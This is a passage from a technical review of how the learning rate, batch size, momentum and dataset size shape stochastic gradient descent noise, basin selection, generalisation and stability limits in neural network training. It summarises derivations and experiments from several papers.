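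The derivation assumes that the gradient error is Gaussian and that the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion. Smith and Le checked the Gaussian assumption on one weight in the output layer of a freshly initialised network. The distribution of this weight's gradient had two peaks across single images, but one slightly skewed peak across batches of 30. This is limited evidence because it covers one weight at the start of training, but it suggests that ordinary batches are large enough for the error to be roughly Gaussian. Researchers have since found cases where the continuous equation fails, mostly at high learning rates.

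The derivation does not assume that σ² stays constant as the weights change, so Smith and Le apply it to the whole of training. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, had assumed a constant σ² and described only the region around a minimum.

### Adding momentum

With momentum μ, each gradient is multiplied by η in the current update, by ημ in the next, by ημ² in the one after that, and so on, for a total of η/(1 − μ). This suggests replacing η in the noise scale with η/(1 − μ), and the full derivation gives the same result.

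Smith and Le model momentum as a particle with mass, which keeps moving until friction slows it:

d²w/dt² = −κ · dw/dt − ∇C + noise(t)

Here κ is the friction. They let the variance of the noise grow in proportion to κ, because then a change in friction alone doesn't change where the particle spends its time in the long run. They cut time into steps of length Δt/N and compare the result with the usual momentum update. The two agree if

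- η = (Δt)²/N
- μ = 1 − κΔt/N

Matching the noise in one step gives g ≈ NΔt/(Bκ). Substituting κ = N(1 − μ)/Δt and then (Δt)² = ηN gives

g ≈ ηN/(B(1 − μ))

With η = 0.1, B = 128, N = 50,000 and μ = 0.9, the noise scale is about 391. Mandt and colleagues found that η, B and μ also affect how widely the weights spread around a minimum in the long run only through the ratio η/(B(1 − μ)). Settings with the same ratio can still differ in training stability and in how quickly the weights move.

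*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) uses a "gradient noise scale" to choose an efficient batch size. Despite the similar name, this quantity differs from g: it is the variance of the gradient relative to its squared size. When the learning rate falls by some factor, g falls by the same factor, while the gradient noise scale often rises by about as much.

### From noise to the probability of a basin

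To find which basin SGD prefers, it is easier to go back to the average loss L. If one update now takes a time η, the noise adds variance ησ²/B per unit of time. Suppose that this noise is equally strong in every direction and at every point. The equation then also describes a particle in a warm fluid, and physicists know its long-run behaviour. After a long time, the probability of finding the weights at w is

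P(w) ∝ exp(−L(w)/τ), with τ = ησ²/(2B)

The temperature τ determines how strongly the particle's distribution concentrates at low loss. Jastrzębski and colleagues give a different constant in the exponent, but their differential equation leads to this one. The temperature is proportional to η/B with either constant.

The probability of a basin is the total probability of all the points in it. Near minimum i, the loss is about Lᵢ + ½λd² at a distance d along a direction with curvature λ. Adding up exp(−λd²/(2τ)) over all d gives √(2πτ/λ), so a direction with four times the curvature contributes half as much room. Doing this for every direction multiplies the curvatures together, and the product of the Hessian's eigenvalues is its determinant. Leaving out factors that are the same for every basin,

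P(basin i) ∝ exp(−Lᵢ/τ) / √(det Hᵢ) = exp(−Fᵢ/τ), where Fᵢ = Lᵢ + (τ/2) log det Hᵢ

F, which physicists call the free energy, combines a basin's depth with its volume, and the basin with the lowest F is the most likely. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, prove the formula for a more general kind of SGD, in which a fixed matrix rescales the steps for different weights.

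Take two basins. The loss at the bottom of the deep one is 0.01 lower, and the log-determinant of the flat one is lower by 4. The determinant of the flat basin is then about 55 times smaller, which gives it √55, or about 7.4 times, as much room. The free energies differ by

F(deep) − F(flat) = −0.01 + (τ/2) · 4 = −0.01 + 2τ

The difference is zero at τ = 0.005, where a run is equally likely to be in either basin. The table shows other temperatures, assuming that a batch size of 512 gives τ = 0.005 and that the learning rate stays fixed.

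| Batch size | Temperature τ | Probability of the deep basin | Probability of the flat basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,560 | 0.001 | 99.97% | 0.03% |
| 1,024 | 0.0025 | 88% | 12% |
| 512 | 0.005 | 50% | 50% |
| 256 | 0.01 | 27% | 73% |
| 128 | 0.02 | 18% | 82% |

The flat basin's share never exceeds 88%, or odds of 7.4 to 1, at any temperature. This is because noise only weakens the advantage of the other basin's lower loss and doesn't make the flat basin larger.

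The formula uses the determinant, while most experiments measure the largest eigenvalue. Doubling the largest eigenvalue raises the log-determinant by only 0.69, but raising the curvature by 1% in every direction of a network with a million weights raises the log-determinant by almost 10,000. So in a large network, small differences spread over many directions affect the free energy much more than one steep direction does, and a basin with a large top eigenvalue can still have a low free energy.

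Directions with no curvature cause a further difficulty, because their eigenvalues are zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A network with more weights than it needs has many such directions. Smith and Le suggest counting only the eigenvalues that are at least as large as the coefficient of the weight penalty.

### What the basin formula assumes

The derivation of g allows the noise to vary from place to place, but the basin formula assumes that the noise has the same strength everywhere and in every direction. It also assumes very small steps and a run long enough to reach equilibrium, where it has visited every basin often enough for the probabilities to settle. Jastrzębski and colleagues, who derived the same ratio of probabilities, called these assumptions too restrictive to carry over directly to practical training. Whether real runs last long enough to cross between basins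 is a separate question.

Near a minimum, the covariance of minibatch noise resembles the Hessian, so the noise is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most. Zhang, Saxe and colleagues (2018), in *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning*, tested whether this pattern affects which minimum a run finds. They trained a network with 1,320 weights to tell aeroplanes from cars, using 500 small images, and compared SGD with gradient descent plus artificial noise that had the same variance for each weight but no correlations between weights. Over 50 runs from random starting points, SGD found flatter solutions on average, judged by the sum of the logarithms of the Hessian's eigenvalues.

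This experiment is evidence against treating g or η/B as a complete description of the noise, because two kinds of noise with the same strength gave different results. But the experiment was small, and the Hessian had some negative eigenvalues, which a true minimum cannot have, so the group ignored every eigenvalue smaller than the magnitude of the most negative one. The direction of the effect can also vary, as Xu and colleagues' result for uneven label errors shows.

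The strength of the noise can also change during training. Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, measured the temperature of training runs instead of computing it from η/B. They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 for 1.6 million steps at a batch size of 128 and a range of fixed learning rates, keeping the size of the weights constant. For each learning rate they recorded the final training loss and the entropy, a measure of how widely the weights spread. They then calculated the temperature as the change in loss divided by the change in entropy between neighbouring learning rates.

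For a network too small to fit all the training images, the temperature rose smoothly with the learning rate, as the theory predicts. A network eight times as wide gave a similar curve for learning rates between 0.001 and 0.01. At lower learning rates, its temperature fell towards zero during training, and the network converged to a minimum. Sadrtdinov and colleagues explain that when a network can fit every example perfectly, the gradient of each example is zero at the minimum, so the gradient no longer varies between batches. In the formula, σ² and therefore τ go to zero, even though η/B has not changed.

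This limits what η/B can predict in most experiments on sharpness, where the networks fit their training data. Two runs with the same η/B can have different temperatures if one has fitted its data more closely. Temperature may also differ between layers. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) cites work from 2021 that defined a separate temperature for each layer and found that it depended on the training settings in a more complicated way than η/B.

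### What the dataset size does

The noise scale g contains N, but the temperature τ does not, apart from a small correction. The difference comes from the choice of loss. With the summed loss, the basin formula starts from

P(w) ∝ exp(−2C(w)/(gσ²))

Substituting C = N·L and g ≈ ηN/B into the exponent gives −2NLB/(ηNσ²). N cancels, leaving −2LB/(ησ²), which is −L/τ. Doubling the dataset from 50,000 to 100,000 examples at η = 0.1 and B = 128 doubles g from 39 to 78. It also doubles every difference in summed loss, so the odds of ending up in one basin rather than another stay the same, provided the basins' average loss and curvature do too.

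This is why Mandt and colleagues and Jastrzębski and colleagues could leave out N. Zhang and colleagues did the same in their 2025 study of merging. They measured noise as η/(B(1 − μ)) times the total gradient variance, which also captures the effect of data augmentation.

The size of the dataset still matters for large batches. Keeping the exact form of g gives

τ = (ησ²/(2B)) · (1 − B/N)

The last factor lowers the temperature by 0.3% for B = 128 and N = 50,000, and by 10% for the large batches that Keskar and colleagues used, which were a tenth of the dataset. *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size* (2017) uses the formula to cut the noise late in training by increasing the batch size instead of lowering the learning rate, as is usual. The increase is chosen to cut the noise by the same amount. Once the batch reaches about a tenth of the dataset, the method switches back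 to lowering the learning rate.

N also sets the number of updates in an epoch. Jastrzębski and colleagues point out that multiplying both η and B by the same factor makes each update larger and the updates fewer in the same proportion, so the learning curves should match when plotted against epochs. If the dataset doubles while η and B stay fixed, a run with the same number of epochs has twice as many updates.

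Finally, N affects which temperature is best. Smith and Le judge a minimum by its Bayesian evidence, which measures how well the whole region around the minimum accounts for the training labels, not just its lowest point. For a minimum with summed loss C, the negative logarithm of the evidence is approximately

C + ½ Σ log(λᵢ/λ₀)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian of C and λ₀ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. Since C = N·L, this equals N · (L + (1/(2N)) log det H) plus terms that are the same for every minimum. The expression in brackets is the free energy at a temperature of 1/N. At that temperature, and under the same assumptions, SGD would choose basins in proportion to their evidence.

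Mandt and colleagues derived the same temperature while looking for the constant learning rate that makes the spread of the weights around a minimum match the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of weights that are plausible given the data. That rate is η = 2B/(Nσ²), where σ² is the average gradient variance per weight. Substituting it into τ = ησ²/(2B) gives τ = 1/N.

In the example with two basins, a temperature of 0.005 corresponds to 200 training examples, and with that little data the evidence for the two basins is equal. With 50,000 examples, the best temperature is 0.00002 and the deep basin is far better, because a difference of 0.01 in average loss is much less likely to be due to chance. So the best temperature is lower with more data, and the best η/B should fall in proportion to 1/N. Equivalently, the best g should stay the same, so the best batch size is proportional to ηN.

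The Bayesian evidence also avoids the rescaling objection of Dinh and colleagues. Keeping the model the same when a layer is rescaled requires changing the penalty on its weights, which leaves the ratio λᵢ/λ₀ unchanged.

Smith and Le tested the evidence on a simple classifier with 784 weights and a bias, trained to separate 800 images of handwritten zeros and ones. With random labels, the classifier memorised the images, and the evidence was correctly higher for guessing than for the trained model. With true labels, the evidence was highest at the same penalty strength that gave the lowest test loss. But this model has only one minimum, so the test supports using the evidence to predict generalisation but doesn't show that SGD finds minima with high evidence.

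### Looking for a best batch size

According to Smith and Le, the gradient pushes a run towards deep minima and noise pushes it towards broad ones. Test accuracy should therefore peak at some intermediate noise scale, and the best batch size should be proportional to ηN/(1 − μ).

Their main network had one hidden layer of 800 ReLU units. They trained it on only 1,000 MNIST images, to compare small batches with the full dataset, and used a learning rate of 1.0, momentum of 0.9 and no weight penalty. Batches of 30 took longer to converge than the full batch but gave better test accuracy after about a thousand updates. They also tried batch sizes from 1 to 1,000. The network failed to train with batches smaller than about 10, and accuracy after 10,000 steps peaked at an intermediate batch size.

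They then changed one setting at a time and looked for the best batch size again:

| Setting changed | Length of each run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate η | 10,000/η steps | Best B proportional to η across two orders of magnitude |
| Number of training images N | 10,000 steps | Best B proportional to N above about 20,000 images |
| Momentum μ | 10,000 steps | Best B close to proportional to 1/(1 − μ) |

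Peak accuracy in the learning-rate sweep held steady up to a learning rate of about 3 and then fell quickly. Smith and Le attribute the fall to steps too long for the continuous equation to describe.

The sweeps agree with the predictions, but the learning-rate and dataset-size plots would look the same if the best batch size were simply the one that gave the right number of epochs. The learning-rate sweep ran for 10,000/η steps, so a batch size proportional to η always gives the same number of passes over the data. The dataset-size sweep ran for 10,000 steps, so a batch size proportional to N does too. The momentum sweep is better evidence for the noise scale, because the number of steps was fixed and the best batch size, and therefore the number of epochs, still rose with μ.

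Other results suggest that the effect depends on the set-up. The gap between small and large batches shrank considerably when Smith and Le added a penalty on large weights, and it also narrowed as the training set grew. So the noise may have partly substituted for the missing penalty. The sweeps also measured accuracy rather than curvature, so they support a best noise level but don't show that flatter minima are the reason for it.

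Park, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Network Width on Stochastic Gradient Descent and Generalization*, repeated the search on a larger scale. They trained fully connected networks, convolutional networks and ResNets on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 20 random starts for each setting and the learning rate held constant during training. They searched for the best noise scale twice, first varying the batch size at a fixed learning rate, then varying the learning rate at a fixed batch size. Without batch normalisation, both searches gave nearly the same best noise scale and the same test accuracy.

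Park and colleagues also show that the best g is not universal. A learning rate has units of squared weight size divided by loss, so they divide g by the square of the typical initial weight size. The best value of this normalised noise scale rose in proportion to network width. With standard weight initialisation, this means the best η/B stays the same as the network widens. However, the highest stable learning rate falls with width, so the largest batch that can still reach the best noise scale gets smaller.

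With batch normalisation, the gradient of one example depends on the rest of its batch, so Smith and Le's derivation no longer applies. Park and colleagues still saw a similar trend in ResNets.

### The ratio η/B and the curvature of the endpoint

Much of the theory from 2017 describes a run that stays near one minimum, whereas the basin formula compares different minima. For a weight with curvature λ and gradient variance σ², Mandt and colleagues' result gives a variance of ησ²/(2Bλ) around the minimum. Their theory also covers noise that differs between directions. Its predicted spreads closely matched those measured in SGD runs on a linear regression for wine quality.

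Jastrzębski and colleagues used this kind of calculation to connect η/B to flatness. The spread raises the average loss above the minimum by ½λ times the variance, which is ησ²/(4B) per direction. They then assume that the gradient covariance equals the Hessian, so that σ² = λ in each direction. Adding up all directions gives

average loss above the minimum = (η/(4B)) · Tr(H)

where Tr(H) is the trace of the Hessian. With η = 0.1, B = 128 and a trace of 100, the loss stays about 0.02 above the minimum. If two runs end with the same loss above the minimum and one has twice the noise ratio, that run must be at a minimum with half the trace. But the trace of any one minimum is fixed, and more noise there only raises the loss. The equation describes a trade-off between noise, loss and flatness, and doesn't show that noise moves a run to a flatter place.

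The learning rate, the batch size and the gradient covariance are the three factors in the paper's title. Luo and Wang (2020), in *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?*, tested the relationship numerically and found that it may not hold outside the special case that Jastrzębski and colleagues considered. Their results support a more general relationship in which the Hessian is a separate fourth factor.

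Jastrzębski and colleagues' experiments mostly support the importance of η/B. They trained VGG-11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with two equal ratios, η/B = 0.001/128 and 0.005/640, and the learning curves matched closely. With larger batches on VGG-11 and ResNet-56, scaling the learning rate in proportion to B reproduced the small-batch curve better than Hoffer and colleagues' square-root rule did.

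The experiments covered a grid of learning rates from 0.005 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 25 to 1,000. Each network had four fully connected layers with batch normalisation and was trained on Fashion-MNIST for 300 epochs. The comparison included only networks that reached about 100% training accuracy. As the ratio of learning rate to batch size (η/B) rose, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, a measure of curvature, fell and validation accuracy improved. Networks with the same ratio but different batch sizes had similar validation accuracy.

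This grid comes closer to testing claim (a), that noise decides sharpness, than the 2016 experiments did, because it varies both settings and the ratio η/B accounts for most of the pattern. But every run lasted 300 epochs, so runs with a higher η/B also had a larger total learning rate, summed over all steps. Batch normalisation also makes the measured curvature depend on the size of the weights, as in the networks of Keskar and colleagues.

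To vary the noise during training, the group also trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with schedules that switched the learning rate or the batch size back and forth by a factor of five. They tuned each schedule separately.

| Schedule | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constant learning rate and batch size | 19.5 | 88.2% |
| Learning rate switches between two values | 11.0 | 90.2% |
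| Batch size switches between two values | 9.0 | 90.2% |

Switching either the learning rate or the batch size gave about the same accuracy and roughly halved the curvature, which fits the idea that both work through the noise. The networks also did better on new data at a high η/B when they were trained to memorise MNIST labels, a quarter or half of which had been replaced with random ones.

Jastrzębski and colleagues multiplied η = 0.1 and B = 50 by the same factor, which kept their ratio fixed. The learning curves matched for small factors but separated as the factor grew, and they separated more with a smaller training set. The derivation predicts this, since long steps break the continuous approximation and large batches make up a larger share of a small dataset.

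Zhou and colleagues tested the ratio η/B on language models with 93 and 170 million parameters, using AdamW rather than the plain SGD of the 2017 papers. After a fixed amount of training, they reduced η/B by a factor of 16 in three ways: cutting the learning rate, raising the batch size, or cutting the learning rate by a factor of four and raising the batch size by the same factor. The three validation loss curves were nearly identical. Cutting only the learning rate, by a factor of four, gave a clearly different curve.

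They also compared the loss around the final weights at batch sizes from 0.49 to 7.8 million tokens, with the learning rate and the number of updates fixed. Smaller batches gave wider valleys with higher loss. The free-energy formula predicts this trend, but a run that stays in one valley would also have a higher loss at higher noise, so the experiment doesn't show that batch size determined which basin a run ended in.

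Runs that increased the batch size at different times ended up on the same loss curve once their batch sizes matched. Zhou and colleagues say their theory cannot fully explain this. The result suggests that the loss depends mostly on the current noise level and little on earlier noise, although two networks with the same loss could still be in different basins.

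## 2018 to 2026: tests of the noise explanation in large-batch training

The 2017 theory predicts that runs with the same η/B behave alike, but it does not explain why small batches often give better test accuracy. Researchers later tried to separate the effects of gradient noise, the number of updates and learning-rate tuning, and one group removed the gradient noise altogether.

### Replacing learning-rate cuts with larger batches

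If only the noise scale matters, raising the batch size should work as well as cutting the learning rate. *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size* tested this with a Wide-ResNet (a ResNet with more channels in each layer) on CIFAR-10. One schedule divided the learning rate by 5 at several points. Another kept the learning rate constant and multiplied the batch size by 5 at the same points. A hybrid raised the batch size once and cut the learning rate after that. All three schedules had almost identical training curves when plotted against epochs, and almost identical test accuracies. The match held for SGD with and without momentum and for Adam.

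Other schedules started with a higher learning rate or momentum and a larger batch size, chosen to keep η/(B(1 − μ)) the same. All ran for the same number of epochs.

| Schedule | Initial η | Initial B | μ | Updates | Median test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the learning rate | 0.1 | 128 | 0.9 | about 80,000 | 94.3% |
| Raise the batch size | 0.1 | 128 | 0.9 | about 29,000 | 94.2% |
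| Raise the batch size, higher initial η | 0.5 | 640 | 0.9 | under 6,500 | 94.2% |
| Raise the batch size, higher initial η and μ | 0.5 | 3,200 | 0.98 | under 2,500 | 93.5% |

Accuracy barely changed when the number of updates fell more than twelvefold, so too few updates can't be the whole reason large batches do worse. The high-momentum run lost 0.8 points despite having the same noise ratio. The paper's explanation is that old gradients take about B/(N(1 − μ)) epochs to fade from the momentum average. That is 0.03 epochs for the top row of the table but 3.2 for the bottom row, which is slow enough to hold back training.

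On ImageNet, raising the batch size from 8,192 to 81,920 at the first scheduled learning rate drop gave accuracies of 78.1% and 76.8% in two runs, compared with 78.7% and 77.8% for cutting the learning rate. Raising the batch size reduced the number of updates from about 14,000 to under 6,000.

All these schedules had about the same noise ratio at each epoch, so comparing them cannot show whether noise improves accuracy. A test of that has to vary the noise while keeping everything else as equal as possible.

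### Tuning and equal numbers of updates

Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, argued that much of the small-batch advantage comes from comparisons that don't tune the learning rate for the large batch, or that fix the number of epochs and so give small batches more updates. They reported that small batches do better for the same number of epochs, while large batches do better for the same number of updates. They also found that no single rule for scaling the learning rate was reliable across networks. But in their own ResNet-50 runs on ImageNet, large batches did worse on the test images, and they argued that more regularisation would narrow that gap.

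Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, replied with an experiment that addressed both problems. They searched over learning rates separately for each batch size, trained 15 networks at each learning rate and averaged the results of the best 12. They used ghost batch normalisation with groups of 64 to keep the normalisation noise from changing with batch size.

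Smith and colleagues first trained with each batch size for 200 epochs. Without momentum, test accuracy did not depend on the batch size B up to 512, and the best learning rate η rose in proportion to B. Above 512, the best learning rate stopped rising and accuracy fell. They describe this as a change from a regime where noise limits the learning rate to one where the curvature of the loss limits it, so η can no longer rise enough to keep η/B constant. Momentum helped only in the large-batch regime.

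They then gave each batch size 9,765 updates. The table also shows the corresponding number of epochs and the noise ratio at the best learning rate, both calculated from their settings.

| Batch size | Epochs | Test accuracy | Final training loss | Best η/(1 − μ) | Noise ratio η/(B(1 − μ)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 50 | 93.5% | 0.232 | 4 | 0.0156 |
| 1,024 | 200 | 94.5% | 0.107 | 8 | 0.0078 |
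| 2,048 | 400 | 94.9% | 0.058 | 8 | 0.0039 |
| 4,096 | 800 | 94.7% | 0.025 | 16 | 0.0039 |
| 8,192 | 1,600 | 94.6% | 0.017 | 4 | 0.0005 |
| 16,384 | 3,200 | 92.5% | 0.019 | 32 | 0.0020 |
| 32,768 | 6,400 | 89.9% | 0.039 | 32 | 0.0010 |

Networks trained with the largest batches fitted the training data better than those trained with a batch size of 2,048, but were up to 5 points less accurate on the test set, so poor optimisation can't explain the gap. Training for too long probably wasn't the cause either, because stopping earlier did not help at a batch size of 16,384. Accuracy also fell at very large batch sizes in a Wide-ResNet without batch normalisation, a larger Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-100, an autoencoder, and a recurrent language model.

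The result also qualifies Keskar and colleagues' claim. A large batch did no harm until it reached about a third of the dataset, and increasing the batch size up to 2,048 improved accuracy.

The last column of the table fits the noise explanation less well. The noise ratio fell eightfold between batch sizes of 4,096 and 8,192, but accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. At 16,384 the ratio was four times as high as at 8,192, but accuracy was 2.1 points lower. The best learning rate was uncertain at the largest batch sizes, and at 32,768 any value of η/(1 − μ) from 1 to 32 did about equally well. Still, the noise ratio alone doesn't predict which of these networks is more accurate.

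Another experiment better supports the idea of an ideal noise level. Smith and colleagues fixed the batch size at 64 and varied the length of training from 50 to 6,400 epochs. As training got longer, the learning rate that gave the lowest training loss fell by a factor of 16, while the one that gave the best test accuracy fell by only a factor of 2. When they tuned the initial and final learning rates separately, the best initial rate stayed the same above 400 epochs, while the best final rate fell quickly. So training benefited from high noise early and low noise at the end. Smith and colleagues limit these conclusions to the networks they trained and the type of schedule they used.

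### Training without gradient noise

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 images in every batch. The network reached 95.68% validation accuracy, comparable to a strong SGD baseline. These runs still used random data augmentation. Accuracy was also above 95% without it, when the gradients had no randomness.

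Full-batch training with standard settings gave a sharp solution that neither fitted the data well nor generalised. Three changes fixed this. Geiping and colleagues trained for more steps, limited the length of the gradient (gradient clipping), and added explicit penalties to the loss. They based the penalty on earlier theory, which found that finite steps make SGD behave roughly as if it were minimising a different loss:

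L(w) + (η/4) · (average squared length of the minibatch gradients)

A squared minibatch gradient is, on average, the squared full gradient plus the variance due to sampling. If V is the variance of the gradient from one example to the next, added up over all weights, the expression becomes approximately

L(w) + (η/4) · |∇L|² + (η/(4B)) · V

The middle term depends on the step length and remains with full batches. The last term is proportional to η/B and disappears when the batch contains every example. Small-batch SGD therefore acts as if the loss penalized regions where the gradient varies a lot between examples, which agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that SGD prefers solutions with small fluctuations. Someone training with full batches can add this penalty to the loss.

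Geiping and colleagues showed that SGD's random sampling is not necessary for high accuracy. Their result is compatible with η/B mattering in ordinary training, because η/B sets the strength of the penalty they had to replace. They tested only one dataset and mostly one kind of network, and full-batch training takes far more computation than SGD.

Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, tested whether Gaussian noise could replace SGD's noise. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 in three ways, all with a learning rate of 0.8. SGD with a batch size of 125 reached 89.4% test accuracy, and full-batch gradient descent reached 75.5%. Full-batch gradient descent with added Gaussian noise, matched to the variances and correlations of SGD's noise, reached 89.3%. So the size and direction of the noise mattered in this setting,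 but its exact distribution did not. The low accuracy of plain gradient descent is partly due to an interaction between normalisation layers and weight decay (a constant pull on the weights towards zero), so it probably overstates how much accuracy a well-designed noiseless recipe would lose.

### When the differential equation holds

The theory behind g approximates SGD's separate steps as continuous motion. Mathematicians had proved that this approximation is accurate only for very small learning rates, at which SGD follows the same path as full-batch gradient descent, so noise makes no difference. Li and colleagues asked whether the approximation also works at the learning rates people use.

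Simulating the equation directly would mean computing the full gradient and its covariance at every tiny time step. Li and colleagues found a cheaper method. They divided the learning rate by a whole number l and took l times as many steps. To stop the noise from shrinking, they computed two minibatch losses at each step and combined them with the weights

(1 + √(2l − 1))/2 and (1 − √(2l − 1))/2

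The weights add up to 1, so the average gradient stays the same. Their squares add up to l, so the gradient's variance is l times larger. The total noise over l small steps then equals that of one ordinary step. With l = 1 the method is ordinary SGD. Li and colleagues proved that the method approaches the differential equation as l grows.

In common image-classification settings, this method's accuracy curves closely followed SGD's. The differential equation is therefore a reasonable model of accuracy in those settings, but similar accuracy curves don't show that the weights end up in similar places.

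Li and colleagues also worked out when the equation must fail for networks with normalisation layers. Rescaling the weights of such a network doesn't change its output, so the gradient is always at right angles to the weights. By Pythagoras' theorem, a step of length s therefore adds s² to the squared length of the weight vector. One step of length 0.1 adds 0.01, while ten steps of length 0.01 add 0.001 in total. In the equation's continuous motion, the smooth part of the movement adds nothing and only the noise lengthens the weights, whereas in real SGD both parts do. The equation can match SGD only if the noise part is much larger than the smooth part, which means that the variance of the minibatch gradient must exceed the squared length of the full gradient.

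The variance falls as 1/B, so this condition eventually fails as the batch grows. Li and colleagues estimate the largest batch size for which the linear scaling rule works as about

2V/|∇L|²

where the factor of 2 reflects how close they required two runs to be. Both quantities come from a single run with small batches. For one ResNet on CIFAR-10, they predicted that the rule would fail at a batch size of 1,024. At that batch size, the simulated equation did settle on a different path from SGD.

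When the rule failed in this way, SGD lost accuracy but the simulated equation did not. The noise ratio was the same in both, so SGD's long steps must have caused the drop in accuracy. The failure that Goyal and colleagues reported at a batch size of 16,384 fits this pattern.

### The gradient noise scale

Li and colleagues' limit on the batch size is twice the gradient noise scale, V/|∇L|², which McCandlish and colleagues introduced in 2018. Unlike g, this scale indicates how many examples are worth averaging in one step.

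Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGNS*, retrace the derivation. Suppose for simplicity that the loss has the same curvature λ in every direction. A step with learning rate η then changes the loss, on average, by

−η|∇L|² + ½η²λ · (|∇L|² + V/B)

The first part is the decrease in loss from going downhill, and the second is the increase from curvature, which noise makes larger. With the best η, one step gains a fraction 1/(1 + B₀/B) of what a noiseless step would gain, where B₀ = V/|∇L|². If B₀ is 1,000, a batch of 500 gets 33% of the noiseless gain, a batch of 1,000 gets 50%, and a batch of 4,000 gets 80%. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 examples quadruples the computation per step but increases the gain by only 60%. McCandlish and colleagues call the batch size at which efficiency falls to half the critical batch size.

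Aach and colleagues measured the gradient noise scale in 433 training runs with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. It reached tens of thousands of images for image classifiers and about a million tokens (short pieces of text) for language models, but only hundreds of images for image generators. Multiplying a language model's learning rate by 8 and 16 changed the noise scale by nearly a factor of ten. In well-tuned runs, the noise scale followed a similar course even when the batch size varied by up to a factor of 16. It tended to overestimate the critical batch size for classifiers and underestimate it for generative models.

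The terms are easy to confuse because Zhou and colleagues use "gradient noise scale" for the quantity proportional to η/B, not for McCandlish's ratio.

### Long steps, small batches and wide networks

Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD*, calculated SGD's fluctuations exactly for linear regression, without assuming that the steps are small. For a single weight with curvature λ and labels whose errors have variance s², their formula becomes

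variance of the weight = (η/B) · s² / (2 − ηλ(1 + 2/B))

When ηλ is small, the denominator is close to 2 and the variance is proportional to η/B, as the continuous theory predicts. With λ = 1, s² = 1 and η/B fixed at 0.01, the continuous theory gives a variance of 0.005 for every pair of settings. The exact values are different:

| Learning rate | Batch size | Exact variance | Relative to the continuous theory |
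|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.0053 | 1.06 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 0.0102 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 | 150 | 0.0208 | 4.2 |
| 1.9 | 190 | 0.125 | 25 |

The noise ratio is therefore a poor guide when ηλ approaches 2, even in linear regression.

Ziyin and colleagues also attribute failures of the linear scaling rule at small batch sizes to a correction proportional to 1/B². Their formula gives less support for this, because the correction depends on η and B only through η/B and is therefore the same for any two runs with the same ratio. When η/B is high, the correction makes the fluctuations larger than the continuous theory predicts.

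The second half of their work shows that the noise also depends on the training loss, which η/B leaves out. For a squared-error loss, the covariance of the minibatch noise near a minimum is roughly (2L₀/B) times the Hessian, where L₀ is the training loss there, assuming that individual examples have similar losses. Two runs with the same settings and curvature but losses of 0.1 and 0.01 therefore differ tenfold in noise variance. When the training loss is exactly zero, the noise vanishes, as Sadrtdinov and colleagues explained for their large network. SGD then cannot leave the minimum, however sharp it is, if its steps are short enough to be stable there. Ziyin and colleagues point out that some earlier theories wrongly predicted a high chance of escape.

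The best noise scale g also changes with network width. Park and colleagues found that networks of different widths had very similar test accuracy when they trained at the same noise scale below the best one. The wider networks did better mainly because they tolerated more noise before accuracy fell. But SGD can produce only a limited amount of noise, because the learning rate has a highest stable value and the batch size can't go below 1. Park and colleagues suggest that beyond some width the best noise scale may be out of reach, though they had not trained networks wide enough to test this. Convolutional networks with batch normalisation did not follow this pattern, and the wider ones did better over a broad range of learning rates and batch sizes.

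### The stability limit on sharpness

The variance in Ziyin and colleagues' formula becomes infinite when the denominator reaches zero. For large batches this happens at ηλ = 2, and above that value gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum even without noise. The limit on sharpness, 2/η, is therefore 20 at η = 0.1 and 5 at η = 0.4.

Networks often train right at this limit. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues described this behavior in full-batch gradient descent, in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. The sharpness rises steadily during training until it reaches about 2/η. The loss then spikes, but training recovers, and the loss keeps falling unevenly while the sharpness stays close to 2/η. The learning rate therefore decides the final sharpness in these runs, even without noise.

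Changing the batch size at a fixed learning rate leaves 2/η the same, which separates this effect from that of noise. Jastrzębski and colleagues roughly halved the curvature with a schedule that switched only the batch size, and the full-batch limit cannot explain that drop.

A stability limit that includes minibatches can. In 2018, Wu and colleagues derived separate stability conditions for SGD and gradient descent, and found that SGD converges to flatter minima than gradient descent does. The sampling of the batch makes each direction's step slightly too long or too short, and these errors build up over many directions. Lavie, Lauditi and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Model of Adaptive Learning Rate Rescaling*, give a standard form of the condition. SGD is at its stability limit when

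B = sum over all directions of ηλᵢ/(2 − ηλᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian. If the learning rate is small, each term is about ηλᵢ/2 and the sum is η · Tr(H)/2. The limit is then

Tr(H) = 2B/η

For small batches, the noise ratio therefore caps the trace of the Hessian. For large batches, the term for the steepest direction dominates. It grows without bound as ηλ approaches 2, so the largest eigenvalue is capped at the familiar 2/η.

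Suppose one direction has a curvature of 10 and 1,000 others each have a curvature of 0.1, so the trace is 110. The table shows the highest stable learning rate for several batch sizes, along with the two simpler limits.

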